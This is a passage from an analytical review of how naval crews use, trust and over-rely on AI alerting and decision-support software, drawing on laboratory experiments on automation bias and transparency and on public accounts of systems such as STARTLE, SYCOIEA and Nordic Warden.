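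Neither experiment tested whether people overlook what the machine does not flag, the other form of automation bias, because the adviser, when present, always gave an answer. Better software could make such oversights more common. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

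### Graded alarms, explanations and a first judgement

One proposed remedy is a graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, which marks some alerts as more certain than others. With the detector from the earlier example, a ship could label alerts "probable" if their likelihood ratio is above 100 and "possible" if it is between 1 and 100. On average there would be nine probable alerts, three of them true, and about 246 possible ones, fewer than two of them true. The operator would know which alerts to check first, although the detector would be no more accurate.

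Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, ran four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft while participants also did a tracking or memory task. Participants did worse on these other tasks when the alert threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms, and they still did worse when the alerts had three levels instead of two. Spoken and other audible alerts were more disruptive because they tended to pull attention away from the other task immediately.

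This result makes sense because participants still have to stop and read a "possible" alert to learn its grade. Grading might help more if lower-grade alerts appeared silently in a list. But a busy crew might stop opening the list, which in the example would contain more than a third of the true alerts.

A simpler approach is to tell people how reliable the alarm is. Schuler gave some participants the probability that an alarm or a silence was correct, while others had to learn it from feedback. Those given the probabilities adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. The benefit could be larger at sea, where feedback is poor and an operator may wait months to learn that a system missed something. But the navy would first have to know these probabilities, which change with place and season.

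Explanations of an AI's output have a mixed record. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. For example, an operator can check whether a boat left its fleet eight minutes ago and has not answered a radio call, but has nothing to verify if the alert states only that the boat "shows a suspicious pattern".

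Another proposal is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments did this with every participant, but had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether it reduced errors. It isn't a complete safeguard, because members of the public who had already committed to an answer still followed the AI's advice in nearly a fifth of the rounds where it was wrong.

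The remedy is also awkward for alerts, because an operator who had to judge all 5,000 contacts first would have no use for the software. A display could instead draw attention to a contact but hide the system's score and reasons until the operator has entered an opinion. If that took an extra 30 seconds per alert, 255 alerts would take up about two hours of a four-hour watch. This approach would make more sense for the few alerts that might lead to the use of a weapon, if there was time.

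### Short sessions and long watches

In the gauge experiment, a failure occurred about once a minute for 40 minutes. Cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. A sailor, by contrast, may stand four-hour watches for weeks without a contact of real concern.

Experimenters make threats frequent because rare ones take so long to study. An experiment needs about 200 threats for each alarm design to detect reliably that people catch 90% of threats with one design and 80% with another. Testing both designs takes 1,600 hours of watchkeeping if one threat appears per four-hour session, but less than seven hours if one appears every minute.

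This affects compliance and reliance differently. The experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about how people treat an alarm just after it has sounded wrongly several times. They provide much less about the first time a trusted system misses something, which is when over-reliance does the most damage, according to work that Colcombe reviews. A student who knows that the aid misses failures, and then sees it miss 32 of them, soon learns to watch the gauge. A crew may have used its software for a year without noticing a miss, and the first one it notices could be an attack.

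The experiments also differ from work on a warship in the feedback people get. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student's answer was right. Schuler's participants also used feedback after each trial to adjust how much they relied on the aid. A watch officer who dismisses an alert about a distant boat usually never finds out who was aboard, so even an officer who has handled many alerts has little to learn from.

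Finally, students can stop after an hour, while a warship's crew may have to do the same task again in the middle of the night. Fatigue and boredom could make a crew slower to check alerts or more willing to accept the system's answer, and we can't tell from these experiments which would happen more often.

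## Experiments with naval watchkeeping tasks

Simulations of naval work are much closer to a real watch than experiments with a single gauge and a single alarm. Participants follow many contacts at once, while software gathers information, recommends decisions or carries them out. The longest series is Australian and concerns tracking ships from a submarine. Most of the participants in that series were students, but an American programme tested decision displays on experienced naval officers.

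### Tracking ships from a submarine

A submerged submarine's crew tracks other ships mainly by listening on sonar, and has to estimate their distance, course and speed from changes in their bearing. A track manager maintains the resulting picture and decides which contacts need attention first.

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia and scientists at Australia's defence laboratory turned this job into a computer task for one person. The participant monitors each contact's position and heading, classifies the contact, marks its closest point of approach and dives the submarine when necessary. *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* used the task with both university students and expert track managers, but the later experiments on automation relied on students. *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, a study of submarine command teams, points out that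 this work is also limited because it tested people individually, although crews in a real control room track contacts as a team.

### Degrees of automation

Software can take over four steps of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. The degree of automation rises as software takes over more of these steps, particularly the later ones. At a low degree, the software might calculate where a contact is heading. At a higher degree, it would recommend classifying the contact as a fishing boat, and at the highest, it would enter that classification itself.

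Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments from several fields and found that higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of what was going on and less able to cope when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when software chose actions as well as analysing information. A navy that followed this result would let software sort and calculate but leave every decision to the crew.

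*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft, 2017) reports three experiments with software that gathered and analysed information about contacts but made no decisions. The software ran continuously for some participants. Others switched it on and off themselves, and for a further group it switched on and off as the task became busier or quieter.

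*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) compared similar software with a version that also recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either stopped or began giving wrong advice. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compared software that recommended actions with software that carried them out. In this experiment, the software got a classification wrong late in the task.

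The table compares each kind of software with doing the task unaided, except where it names another comparison.

| Software | Performance and workload | Situation awareness and a task still done by hand | When the software stopped or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers and analyses, always on (2017) | Better performance, lower workload | Both worse | No significant loss on returning to manual work |
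| Gathers and analyses, participant switches it (2017) | Moderately better performance, lower workload | Both worse | No significant loss |
| Gathers and analyses, switches with task load (2017) | No benefit to either | Both worse | No significant loss |
| Gathers and analyses (2020) | Moderately better performance | Both worse | Participants returned to manual work successfully |
| Recommends decisions (2020) | Better performance and lower workload than with either alternative | Manual task worse; no extra cost compared with software that only analysed | Participants coped, even after wrong advice |
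| Recommends actions (2022) | Better performance, lower workload | Manual task worse | Participants noticed the failure more often than those whose software acted by itself |
| Carries out actions (2022) | Perfect performance until the failure, lower workload | No loss in either | Participants noticed the failure less often and classified contacts less accurately just after it |

In the 2017 and 2020 experiments, participants knew less about the contacts when software gathered and analysed information for them, even though they still made the decisions themselves. One likely reason is that people remember what they have had to work out. A student has to look at a tanker to calculate that it has turned north, but may forget the turn a minute later if the software reports it.

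The drop in performance on the manual task matters for the same reason. In the 2017 experiments, this task needed much the same information as the automated ones, so participants who had stopped working with that information did worse at it. On a frigate, software that tracks small boats might make the operator slower at another job that uses the same picture, such as warning the bridge about a ferry on a collision course. A trial that measured only how well the crew tracked small boats would miss this slowdown.

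Automation that switched itself on when the task became busy had the drawbacks of automation without the benefits. The number of contacts may be a poor guide to when a person needs help, since one operator may cope easily with a load that overwhelms another. In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, Loft (2018) recommends basing the switch on measurements of the operator that predict later performance, such as workload. That might work better, but the operator would still have to notice each switch and take over a half-finished task.

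### Noticing that the software is wrong

Participants in all three studies could return to manual work reasonably well once they knew they had to. The 2022 result concerns the period before anyone has told the operator that something is wrong. An operator who has to accept each recommendation has at least one reason to look at the contact. If the software classifies the contact by itself, the task doesn't require the operator to look at it, and an error can stay on the plot while the operator works on something else.

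The same difference may explain why participants did no worse at the manual task when the software acted by itself. Reading and accepting recommendations takes attention, so participants who no longer had to do this had more attention for other work. But they did not use it to check the software.

A single failure late in the task is closer to what a crew would face at sea than the frequent errors in most alarm experiments, but it provides very little data because each participant gives only one yes-or-no result. If 80% of one group would notice the failure and 60% of another would, an experiment needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller experiments can miss even a large difference, so a finding of no significant loss is weak evidence that a system is safe.

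Some failures are also harder to notice than others. An operator whose display goes blank knows to take over, but a wrong classification looks exactly like a right one, and a contact that the software fails to classify may not appear in the operator's work list. The studies in which automation visibly stopped therefore provide little evidence about an alerting system that misses an attacker without any sign of failure.

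### Showing how the software reached its advice

The Australian group's more recent experiments are about transparency, meaning how much of the software's reasoning a display shows. Participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones or robot boats, to send on a mission, so the results are less direct evidence about watchkeeping. A program called the Recommender suggests a vehicle after weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it.

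The high-transparency display shows which weather and other factors the program counted and how much each one changed the result. If the map shows a storm on one vehicle's route but the display has no storm symbol, the participant can see that the program left the storm out. The low-transparency display shows only how much importance the program gave to time, fuel and detectability.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments. When the program was more transparent, participants told good advice from bad more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The gain in accuracy came from accepting more good advice. Participants did not reject significantly more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program overall.

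The study also reports two new experiments that tested whether people would use the extra information better if they had to ask for it. In the first, 73 students completed 150 missions with advice that was right 80% of the time. They accepted 92% of correct advice with the detailed display and 88% with the simple one, but the detailed display did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they had a choice, they asked for the detailed display on only 39% of missions, though it took no extra time, and 12 students never asked for it. They chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not for missions on which a mistake would cost them more money.

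The second experiment, with 88 students, removed a preview of each mission and showed the two displays in separate blocks. Students asked for more detail on 43% of missions, but having the choice again did not improve their accuracy. They trusted the program more when they had the choice than when they always got the simple display. The fact that a crew likes a feature is therefore poor evidence that it helps them find errors.

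Transparency may help most when people distrust a program too much. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 students and members of the public a program that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants had to judge whether its information was accurate as well as whether to follow its advice, so someone who accepted good advice for the wrong reason did not get full credit. People rejected correct advice more often when it came from the less reliable program, but a more detailed display eliminated this difference. The display did not stop people from accepting the 90% reliable program's occasional bad advice.

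A display that shows the evidence may help operators with alert fatigue to recognise a true alert. But even the less reliable program in the experiment was right far more often than a detector with a predictive value of 1.9%. Suppose a detailed display led an operator to accept 4% more of that detector's 4.75 true alerts, matching the gain in the 73-student experiment. The operator would find an extra 0.19 threats in 5,000 contacts. If the display also led the operator to accept 1% more of the 250 false alerts, it would add 2.5 mistakes. Whether the extra threats found justify the extra mistakes depends on what the crew does after accepting an alert.

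The program can also display its level of confidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions each with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw the advice labelled as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels brought no overall benefit. When the stated confidence was lower, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and took longer to decide. The labels changed how readily students agreed, as graded alarms do, but did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong.

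### When time is short

A warship's crew would most need a good explanation of the AI's advice when it has little time to read it. Tatasciore and Loft studied this problem with the uninhabited-vehicle task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Transparency improved how accurately people used the advice but did not offset the harm from time pressure. In their review of the evidence, Tatasciore and colleagues report a similar result for people who have other work to do at the same time.

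Participants in these experiments have little time to decide, but the information they receive is clearly presented. In the 2025 experiments, students had 24 to 30 seconds to compare two vehicles, with all the relevant facts on one screen. A missile that appears 44 seconds before impact leaves a crew about the same amount of time, but the crew may also be hearing radio calls, checking whether its own helicopter is in the way and working with a track that is only seconds old. A display that takes 20 seconds to check may be suitable for a speedboat ten minutes away but useless against the missile.

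### Telling people how reliable an identification aid is

Another way to help people use an imperfect system is to tell them how often it is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. The 24 participants did a soldier's task, deciding whether to shoot at figures in a simulated land battle. Like IFF aboard ship, the aid could identify only friends whose transponders replied, and it marked everyone else as "unknown".

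The experimenters varied how reliable the "unknown" response was and told only half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, or how much evidence a person needs before deciding to shoot. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately when it changed. Trust was related to reliance, but participants' own beliefs about reliability were not. A crew that can repeat a system's error rate in training may therefore still not act on it.

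The threshold rule for alerts gives the appropriate adjustment. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and 80% of "unknown" figures are hostile, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. A participant should then shoot unless the figure's appearance points fairly strongly to a friend. If only 60% are hostile, the threshold rises to 0.67. Someone who does not know which percentage applies has no good way to choose between the two thresholds.

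The number would be very different at sea. In the earlier example, one aircraft in 1,000 was hostile, and a missing identification reply was ten times as common among hostile aircraft as among others. The odds that a silent aircraft is hostile are therefore 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%, and the threshold is about 100 if both kinds of error are equally bad. A useful disclosure would give the crew the share of silent aircraft in these waters that turn out to be hostile, rather than the share of friendly aircraft that the equipment recognises.

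### Showing operators what normal traffic looks like

Alerts from anomaly detectors are particularly hard to explain because they depend on a model of normal traffic that the operator usually cannot see. Riveiro (2014), in *Evaluation of Normal Model Visualization for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Traffic*, tested whether showing that model would help. She based the test on two of the main tasks she had identified during fieldwork in maritime control centres. Participants who saw the model outperformed those who did not.

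Such a display can also show that the model is out of date. For example, if the displayed lane lacks a new detour around a wind farm, a tanker flagged for leaving the lane there is probably harmless. An anomaly score alone would not show this.

Riveiro also asked specialists, who liked the idea and expected it to shorten reaction times and make the system easier to understand and trust. But the experiments on self-selected transparency show that people can trust a system more without using it more accurately. The performance comparison is better evidence than the specialists' expectations, though it used a prototype.

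### Giving a whole team the same information

Operations room crews lose some time asking each other for information that another console already holds. In *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019) tested consoles that each show the information their user needs, whoever produced it. They built a simulated submarine control room with two sonar operators, two people who estimated contacts' distance, course and speed, a periscope camera operator and a track manager.

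In the less integrated version, which resembled current submarines, each result appeared only on the console that produced it. For example, the sonar operator could see how fast a contact's direction was changing, but the person who needed this to estimate the contact's course had to ask for it. The first study used 16 teams of six novices and one expert team from an Australian naval base. The novices each spent nine hours on the study in one day.

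The researchers scored each team by how far its estimated positions were from the true ones throughout the exercise, with a penalty for delay. They multiplied each error by four weights:

| Feature of the contact | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Merchant ship | Fishing boat | Warship |
| Distance | Over 10,000 yards | 5,000 to 10,000 yards | Under 5,000 yards |
| Course | Moving away | Approaching | – |
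| Movement | Steady | Zigzagging | – |

An error about a warship zigzagging towards the submarine from 4,000 yards therefore counts 36 times as much (3 × 3 × 2 × 2) as the same error about a distant merchant ship that is steadily moving away. This weighted score is closer to what a captain cares about than the percentage of contacts a team has located. Under it, a team can also score badly by spending too long on a less important ship.

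With integrated displays, teams in the first study had better situation awareness, built a more accurate picture and reported less mental effort. The second study used 16 teams of five novices, a heavier workload and revised displays. Teams with integrated displays again had better situation awareness and reported lower workload on one questionnaire, but the other workload benefits and some of the gains in team performance did not recur. The weaker results could be due to the revised displays, the heavier workload or chance.

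Integration could also remove a useful check. Michailovs and colleagues note that when operators have to speak to each other, everyone in the room hears which contacts matter and where the information conflicts. If the same data instead appear on every screen, a wrong classification could spread to the whole team without anyone questioning it aloud.

More information can create more work. In a 2003 experiment reported in *Virtual Battle Experiment AS-4*, Huf, Arulampalam and Manning fed tracks from a simulated submarine on patrol to three track managers, to see what a network linking the submarine with other forces would add. The network gave the track managers a more complete picture but raised their workload. Connecting more sensors gives people more contacts to sort, whereas putting existing information where they need it saves them from having to ask for it.

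### Decision displays for naval officers

The U.S. Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Its researchers studied how officers in the combat information center make decisions, and designed displays to suit that process. They concluded that experienced officers usually recognise a situation as a familiar type, and when they can't, try to build an explanation of the evidence.

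The prototype therefore summarised each track's history, ranked the contacts that needed attention and showed when the ship's plans called for a warning or other response as an aircraft approached. One part of the screen listed the evidence for and against a threat assessment and the assumptions it depended on. If an aircraft was descending towards the ship without answering, the evidence against a threat might include that it was on an airliner's route, and the assumptions might include that its radio worked.

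*Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly, Moore and Hutchins, 1998) reports a test of the prototype with eight teams of experienced officers in demanding scenarios close to shore. The teams used their usual system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

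Of these studies, this one has the strongest choice of participants, because the officers were doing something close to their real job, but eight teams is a small sample. The increase in defensive actions against real threats is also hard to interpret, since a display could produce it by making officers quicker to act against every aircraft. To rule that out, a test has to include enough harmless aircraft that look threatening and count the actions taken against them too. The prototype changed several things at once, so the result cannot show how much the list of contrary evidence contributed.

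### How much to automate

Across the studies, automation usually improves the part of the job it takes over, but it can make people worse at related work they still do themselves. The pooled analysis by Onnasch and colleagues suggests that it is safer to limit software to analysing information than to let it recommend decisions or act, but results differ. In the 2020 submarine experiment, software that recommended decisions had more benefits than software that only analysed information, with no extra loss of situation awareness. In the 2022 study, software that acted by itself did not harm situation awareness, but its users were the worst at noticing its error.

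The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. A person with spare time can look around the plot and answer questions about the contacts without checking whether the software classified each one correctly, and so can have good general awareness but miss its errors.

Whether software should enter its own classifications or wait for an operator's approval also depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose, for illustration, that the software classifies 1,000 contacts and gets 10 wrong, while an operator working alone would get 50 wrong. If the operator catches 8 of the software's errors when approving each recommendation, but only 5 when the software enters its own classifications, 2 or 5 errors remain. Both are far fewer than 50. Approving 1,000 recommendations at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, so letting the software enter labels may be the better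 choice when the crew can correct them later. If a label leads directly to a shot, preventing the three extra errors matters far more than saving that time.

The comparison also depends on the software being nearly always right, as the submarine software was until it failed. Software that acted automatically on every alert from the earlier detector would act against about 250 harmless contacts and fewer than five real threats. It could reasonably point a camera at all of them, but the good results for automatic classification do not support letting it do anything that could hurt the people aboard.

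## Trials and use at sea, and what operators report

Navies have tested some alerting software at sea and begun to buy it, but they publish few measurements. Most public information comes from the software's makers, ministries and naval press offices. These sources usually explain what a system is for and what it shows the operator, but they seldom say how often it is wrong. The table covers five systems as public accounts described them up to October 2026.

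| System | What it uses | What the operator gets | Who decides | Latest reported status | Performance figures in those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARTLE (UK) | The warship's own sensors | Alerts and recommendations about aircraft and missiles | The operations room team | Sea trial in 2021 | None |
| SYCOIEA (UK) | Tracks of possible threats | A threat assessment and a proposed response | The operator, who accepts or vetoes it | Research demonstrator in 2023 | None for the program by itself |
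| Intelligent Perception System (US) | Cameras, infrared and navigation sensors | Labels, predicted movements and alerts about dangerous courses | The watch on the bridge and in the operations room | Production contract for five destroyers in October 2026 | None |
| Nordic Warden (UK-led) | AIS, charts and lists of ships | An alert about a ship near a cable or pipeline | Headquarters staff send warnings to allied countries and NATO | Handed over to NATO | Number of warnings sent, not of alerts |
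| Sea-Scan (Ireland) | Vibrations in an undersea cable | A vessel's size, speed and direction | Naval staff, who can send a ship or aircraft | In development | Detected one known ship on every pass |

### STARTLE and SYCOIEA aboard British warships

STARTLE monitors the air picture and alerts sailors to possible threats. Its maker, the British company Roke, says in *What is STARTLE®?* that the software imitates conditioned fear in mammals. An animal that has learned to connect a sound with pain reacts to the sound before identifying its source. Similarly, STARTLE's threat detector picks out a contact and triggers a threat analyser. The software can then point a sensor at the contact or fetch more data about it.

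This design could cut the alerts sailors see from 255 to about 17 if the analyser were as good as the operator in the earlier example, who passed on 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. That would happen only if the extra data exposed the detector's mistakes. STARTLE works from the ship's existing sensors, although Roke presents it as an independent source of information for the operator. A faulty radar track could therefore mislead the detector, the analyser and the sailor.

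The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research arm, paid for the work. In October 2016 Roke announced a contract to put STARTLE into a demonstration combat system. In Shephard Media's *Roke, DSTL working on AI for maritime systems*, Roke's lead software architect, Mike Hook, said two earlier phases had applied the technique to real data from complex scenarios, but he gave no error rates. Naval Technology reports that the third phase was worth £1 million, while UKAuthority's *First use of Startle technology to create situational awareness in evaluating threats* describes it as the third phase of a £1 million investment.

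SYCOIEA covers the next step, which navies call threat evaluation and weapon assignment. It assesses whether tracks are threats and recommends what to do about them. The operator "can accept or veto" each recommendation "depending on the automation mode" (Cooke and Tate, 2023, *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*). The mode therefore determines whether the operator must approve an action before it proceeds ("in the loop") or supervises and can intervene ("on the loop").

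The Royal Navy tested both programs in May 2021 aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, during an exercise off Scotland that included live supersonic missiles. BAE Systems connected them to the ships' combat management systems, the software crews use to view tracks and control weapons. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that SYCOIEA helped teams identify missiles and choose a weapon faster than even the most experienced operator could. The article gives no times and does not specify which automation mode the crews used.

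Even a few seconds would be valuable against a missile that arrives 44 seconds after radar first detects it. Dstl would need to test crews with and without the software, using similar missiles and harmless aircraft, to show that it saved time without causing more mistakes.

Exercises are a poor place to count false alarms. Crews know that missiles are coming, and range staff normally keep civil aircraft away from live firings. A much larger share of alerts will be correct than on an ordinary watch, because threats are more common and harmless contacts are fewer.

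Dstl may have better evidence. Scott reports in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* that the laboratory wanted to evaluate the software's performance and benefit, and to gather live data to improve it. None of these accounts of the trial includes the results.

It is also unclear whether either program has entered regular service. Roke's product page mentions successful sea trials, and Cooke and Tate still called SYCOIEA a research demonstrator two years after the exercise. In January 2025 the defence ministry announced an upgrade to the fleet's combat management systems (*Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded*, 2025). The contract is worth £285 million and covers frigates, destroyers and aircraft carriers, according to Shephard Media's *UK upgrades threat detection systems on its Royal Navy warships*. The upgrade could make programs like these easier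 to add, but the contract is not evidence that the navy has added them.

### Officers' reports from a simulated ship

Dstl has published more about a laboratory project called Intelligent Ship, which connected SYCOIEA to ten other programs for tasks such as navigation, planning and damage control. Dstl's own military advisers, all experienced officers, acted as the captain, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the engineering officer. They worked through a simulated blockade of the English Channel in episodes of about half an hour.

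The final evaluation compared an arrangement in which each program advised its operator separately with one in which the programs also exchanged information with each other. After each episode, the officers filled in questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust.

When the programs were networked, the officers felt less hurried and perhaps less mentally burdened, but their situation awareness fell in the planning and transit episodes. One explanation Cooke and Tate offer is that the officers left the planning to the software. That fits the Australian submarine experiments, in which participants knew less about the contacts when software gathered and analysed the information for them.

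There were only five runs, and the officers had little training with the programs, so Cooke and Tate treat the results as only indicative. The report also gives two contradictory orders for the runs. If the networked runs came first, practice could explain why awareness was better in the later runs without networking. If they came second, practice should have improved the officers' awareness, so the loss of awareness is harder to dismiss.

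Networking also lowered the officers' "propensity to trust", which the questionnaire measured with general statements about, for example, whether automated systems usually work well and whether one should be careful with unfamiliar ones. Separate questions covered trust in the system itself. The officers may therefore have become warier of automation in general without judging that these programs had made mistakes.

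In the first two of the project's four evaluations, observers saw the officers keep using voice calls to check that the software was doing what they had asked, because many automatic processes gave little or no confirmation. CGI, the company that ran the network, built a display to show what each program was doing. The laboratory's servers could not run it alongside everything else, so the officers did the final evaluation without it.

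When an alerting system shows no alerts, this may mean that no contact looks suspicious or that a sensor feed has stopped. An operator can reasonably rely on the absence of alerts only if the display also shows that the software is working and which sensors it is receiving data from.

The programs could also give conflicting advice. A weapons program may recommend a turn that gives a launcher a clear line of fire, while a navigation program recommends against it because a tanker is in the way. The project included another program, CIAO, to resolve conflicts between SYCOIEA and the navigation software. On an American ship, the officer of the deck has a duty to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. If software resolves a conflict before anyone sees it, the officer is less likely to know it occurred.

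Engineers also found that the programs handled time, course and position inconsistently, which can create false alerts. If two systems' clocks differ by ten seconds, an airliner flying at 450 knots will appear in two places 2.3 kilometres apart. Cooke and Tate also note that the project had used only clean, simulated data and had not yet considered safety approval in detail. The evaluation therefore shows how officers reacted to an early set of tools, but gives no error rate for SYCOIEA.

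### Camera alerts on American destroyers

In October 2026 Naval Today reported that the US Navy had awarded Applied Intuition, an American software company, a production contract to install the Intelligent Perception System on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, and draws its results over the picture. The bridge watch's display also shows information from the ship's navigation sensors, while the combat information center sees detected vessels, their types and where they are likely to go.

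Its alerts are about vessels on potentially dangerous courses, not hostile intent. A fishing boat that drifts across a destroyer's path should trigger a collision alert even if its crew is harmless. That alert is correct for the officer of the deck but a false alarm for a tactical action officer looking for attackers. A navy that reported a single accuracy figure for both officers would hide this difference.

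Collision alerts are also easier to learn from, because the crew can see within minutes how close the other vessel came. If an alert predicted a pass at 200 metres, but the vessel held its course and passed two miles away, the alert was plainly wrong. An alert is harder to judge when the destroyer turns because of it, since nobody knows how close the vessel would otherwise have come. Even so, a bridge crew would get far more feedback than an operator who handles alerts about suspicious boats.

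Applied Intuition says that an earlier US Navy programme, the Data Edge Collection Kit, gathered thousands of hours of data for training its models. The number of hours is a poor guide to how well the system will recognise the contacts that matter most, because the data may include many merchant ships in good weather but very few small boats at night in heavy rain, and no attacks.

The new system will keep collecting data at sea, and the company will be able to update it without bringing ships into port. Regular updates could quickly fix a common false alarm, but they could also change the alert rate halfway through a deployment. A crew used to errors around wooden boats might keep discounting those alerts after an update has made them reliable, or keep trusting a label that has become less reliable. Crews would need to hear what has changed, and engineers would need to repeat the tests with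 each version.

The system produces machine-readable records of surface contacts, which could help with the shortage of evidence. The navy can use these records to study traffic patterns and rely less on handwritten logs. Engineers could also use them to count contacts and alerts on every watch, but would need another source to count misses, because the records would not include a boat that the cameras never detected.

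The public account includes no hit rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with lookouts. It comes largely from the company, and the ships' crews have yet to report any experience with the system.

### Nordic Warden and the Baltic cables

Nordic Warden is the best documented of the five systems in actual use. The name refers both to a series of patrols by the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led group of ten northern European countries, and to software that monitors shipping from the group's headquarters at Northwood, near London.

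The patrols came first, in June 2024, when the ten countries contributed 28 ships and six aircraft, shared 99 intelligence reports and tracked 33 "vessels of interest", according to the Joint Expeditionary Force's *JEF Response Option NORDIC WARDEN contributes to the protection of critical underwater* (2024). Another of the group's announcements, *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024), defines vessels of interest as those whose past and present behaviour warrants investigation. These figures cover a month of work by crews and analysts and do not show how many alerts any software raised.

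The group tried out the software during the same summer and activated it around New Year 2025, after Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, was damaged on Christmas Day. Ruitenberg (2025), in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet*, reports that Finland seized the tanker Eagle S, which it suspected of dragging its anchor for nearly 100 kilometres. At 8 knots, a ship would take almost seven hours to cover that distance, so a shore centre that noticed early would have had time to telephone the ship and call the coast guard.

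The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats to undersea* describes software that uses AI to assess AIS and other data and calculates the risk from each vessel that enters one of 22 areas. Staff also registered known ships in Russia's shadow fleet, which Russia uses to avoid sanctions, to watch them closely. When the software identifies a possible risk, the headquarters warns the force's ten countries and NATO.

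Captain Dan Thomas, who was in charge of operations at the headquarters, describes the work in more practical terms in the slide presentation *Joint Expeditionary Force*. The headquarters used software from the American company Palantir to display charts, AIS positions, cables and pipelines. Staff drew boundaries around important areas and set triggers inside them. His example starts when a tanker called Blossom slows below a set speed near a cable. This trigger is an expert rule of the kind described earlier, but the slides also list investment in machine learning among the headquarters' current developments. The public material therefore doesn't show how much of the alerting depended on learned models.

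The rest of the example is a good demonstration of how an operator can check an alert:

1. The operator looked up the ship and found that it was on Britain's sanctions list under an earlier name.
2. The operator replayed its last 12 hours and saw that it had held an expected course.
3. A longer history of its movements in European waters showed nothing else unusual.
4. The headquarters then emailed a short intelligence report, which it calls a "tipper", to its partner countries and NATO.

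The operator assessed the alert using information other than the low speed that had caused it. But the result is hard to classify as right or wrong, because the ship's behaviour turned out to be ordinary and the clearest reason for concern was its identity. A navy looking for saboteurs might call the alert false, while officials enforcing sanctions might call it useful.

The slides give the closest thing to a public measure of workload. By 3 February 2025, the headquarters was watching about 1,300 vessels of interest and had sent 50 tippers since the operation began on 1 January. That is about three every two days, or one for every 26 vessels watched.

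These are only the reports that the staff chose to pass on, so the published figure doesn't show how many alerts they handled. If one alert in ten led to a tipper, the staff would have handled 500 alerts in about 33 days, or two to three in each four-hour watch. That would be an easy load if each took ten minutes to check. If only one in a hundred led to a tipper, there would have been 5,000 alerts, or about 25 per watch, and one analyst would need more than the full four hours to check them.

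Defence Secretary John Healey said the system allowed Britain and its partners to monitor large areas with relatively few resources. There is some support for this, as the software monitored about 40 times as many vessels as the patrols had tracked the previous June. But watching a ship's AIS signal from London is much weaker monitoring than following it with a patrol vessel, particularly if the ship falsifies its position.

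How often it misses suspicious ships is harder to judge. On 26 January 2025, less than four weeks after the operation started, something damaged a data cable between Sweden and Latvia. Sweden detained the bulk carrier Vezhen and had released it by 3 February. Its Bulgarian owner said the anchor had dropped to the seabed in bad weather and that the damage was not intentional. Thomas's slides show reconstructed movements of Vezhen and three other ships, but not whether any of them had triggered an alert before the cable was damaged.

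Even if the damage was an accident, the software may have missed a ship it should have flagged, because Healey said Nordic Warden would help protect cables against extreme negligence as well as sabotage. To judge this, an investigator would need to know what the system showed before the damage, whether anyone looked at it, and whether a call to the ship could have prevented the break. Another of the four ships was waiting for orders north of Gotland, which is an ordinary commercial reason for staying in one place. An alert rule broad enough to flag every possible culprit would also flag many ships like that.

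Baltic Sentry, a NATO operation to protect undersea infrastructure, began in the same month. In April 2026 defence minister Lord Coaker told Parliament that the British-led system had been "subsequently handed over to NATO" under that operation, according to UK Defence Journal. He gave no handover date or alert count. European Security & Defence's *Northern European seabed operations underline the Alliance's collective approach to CUI security* (2026) describes Nordic Warden as a series of deployments since June 2024, without separating the software from the patrols. Comparing the 99 reports of that summer with the 50 tippers of the following winter would therefore mean comparing different activities.

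### Listening through a cable

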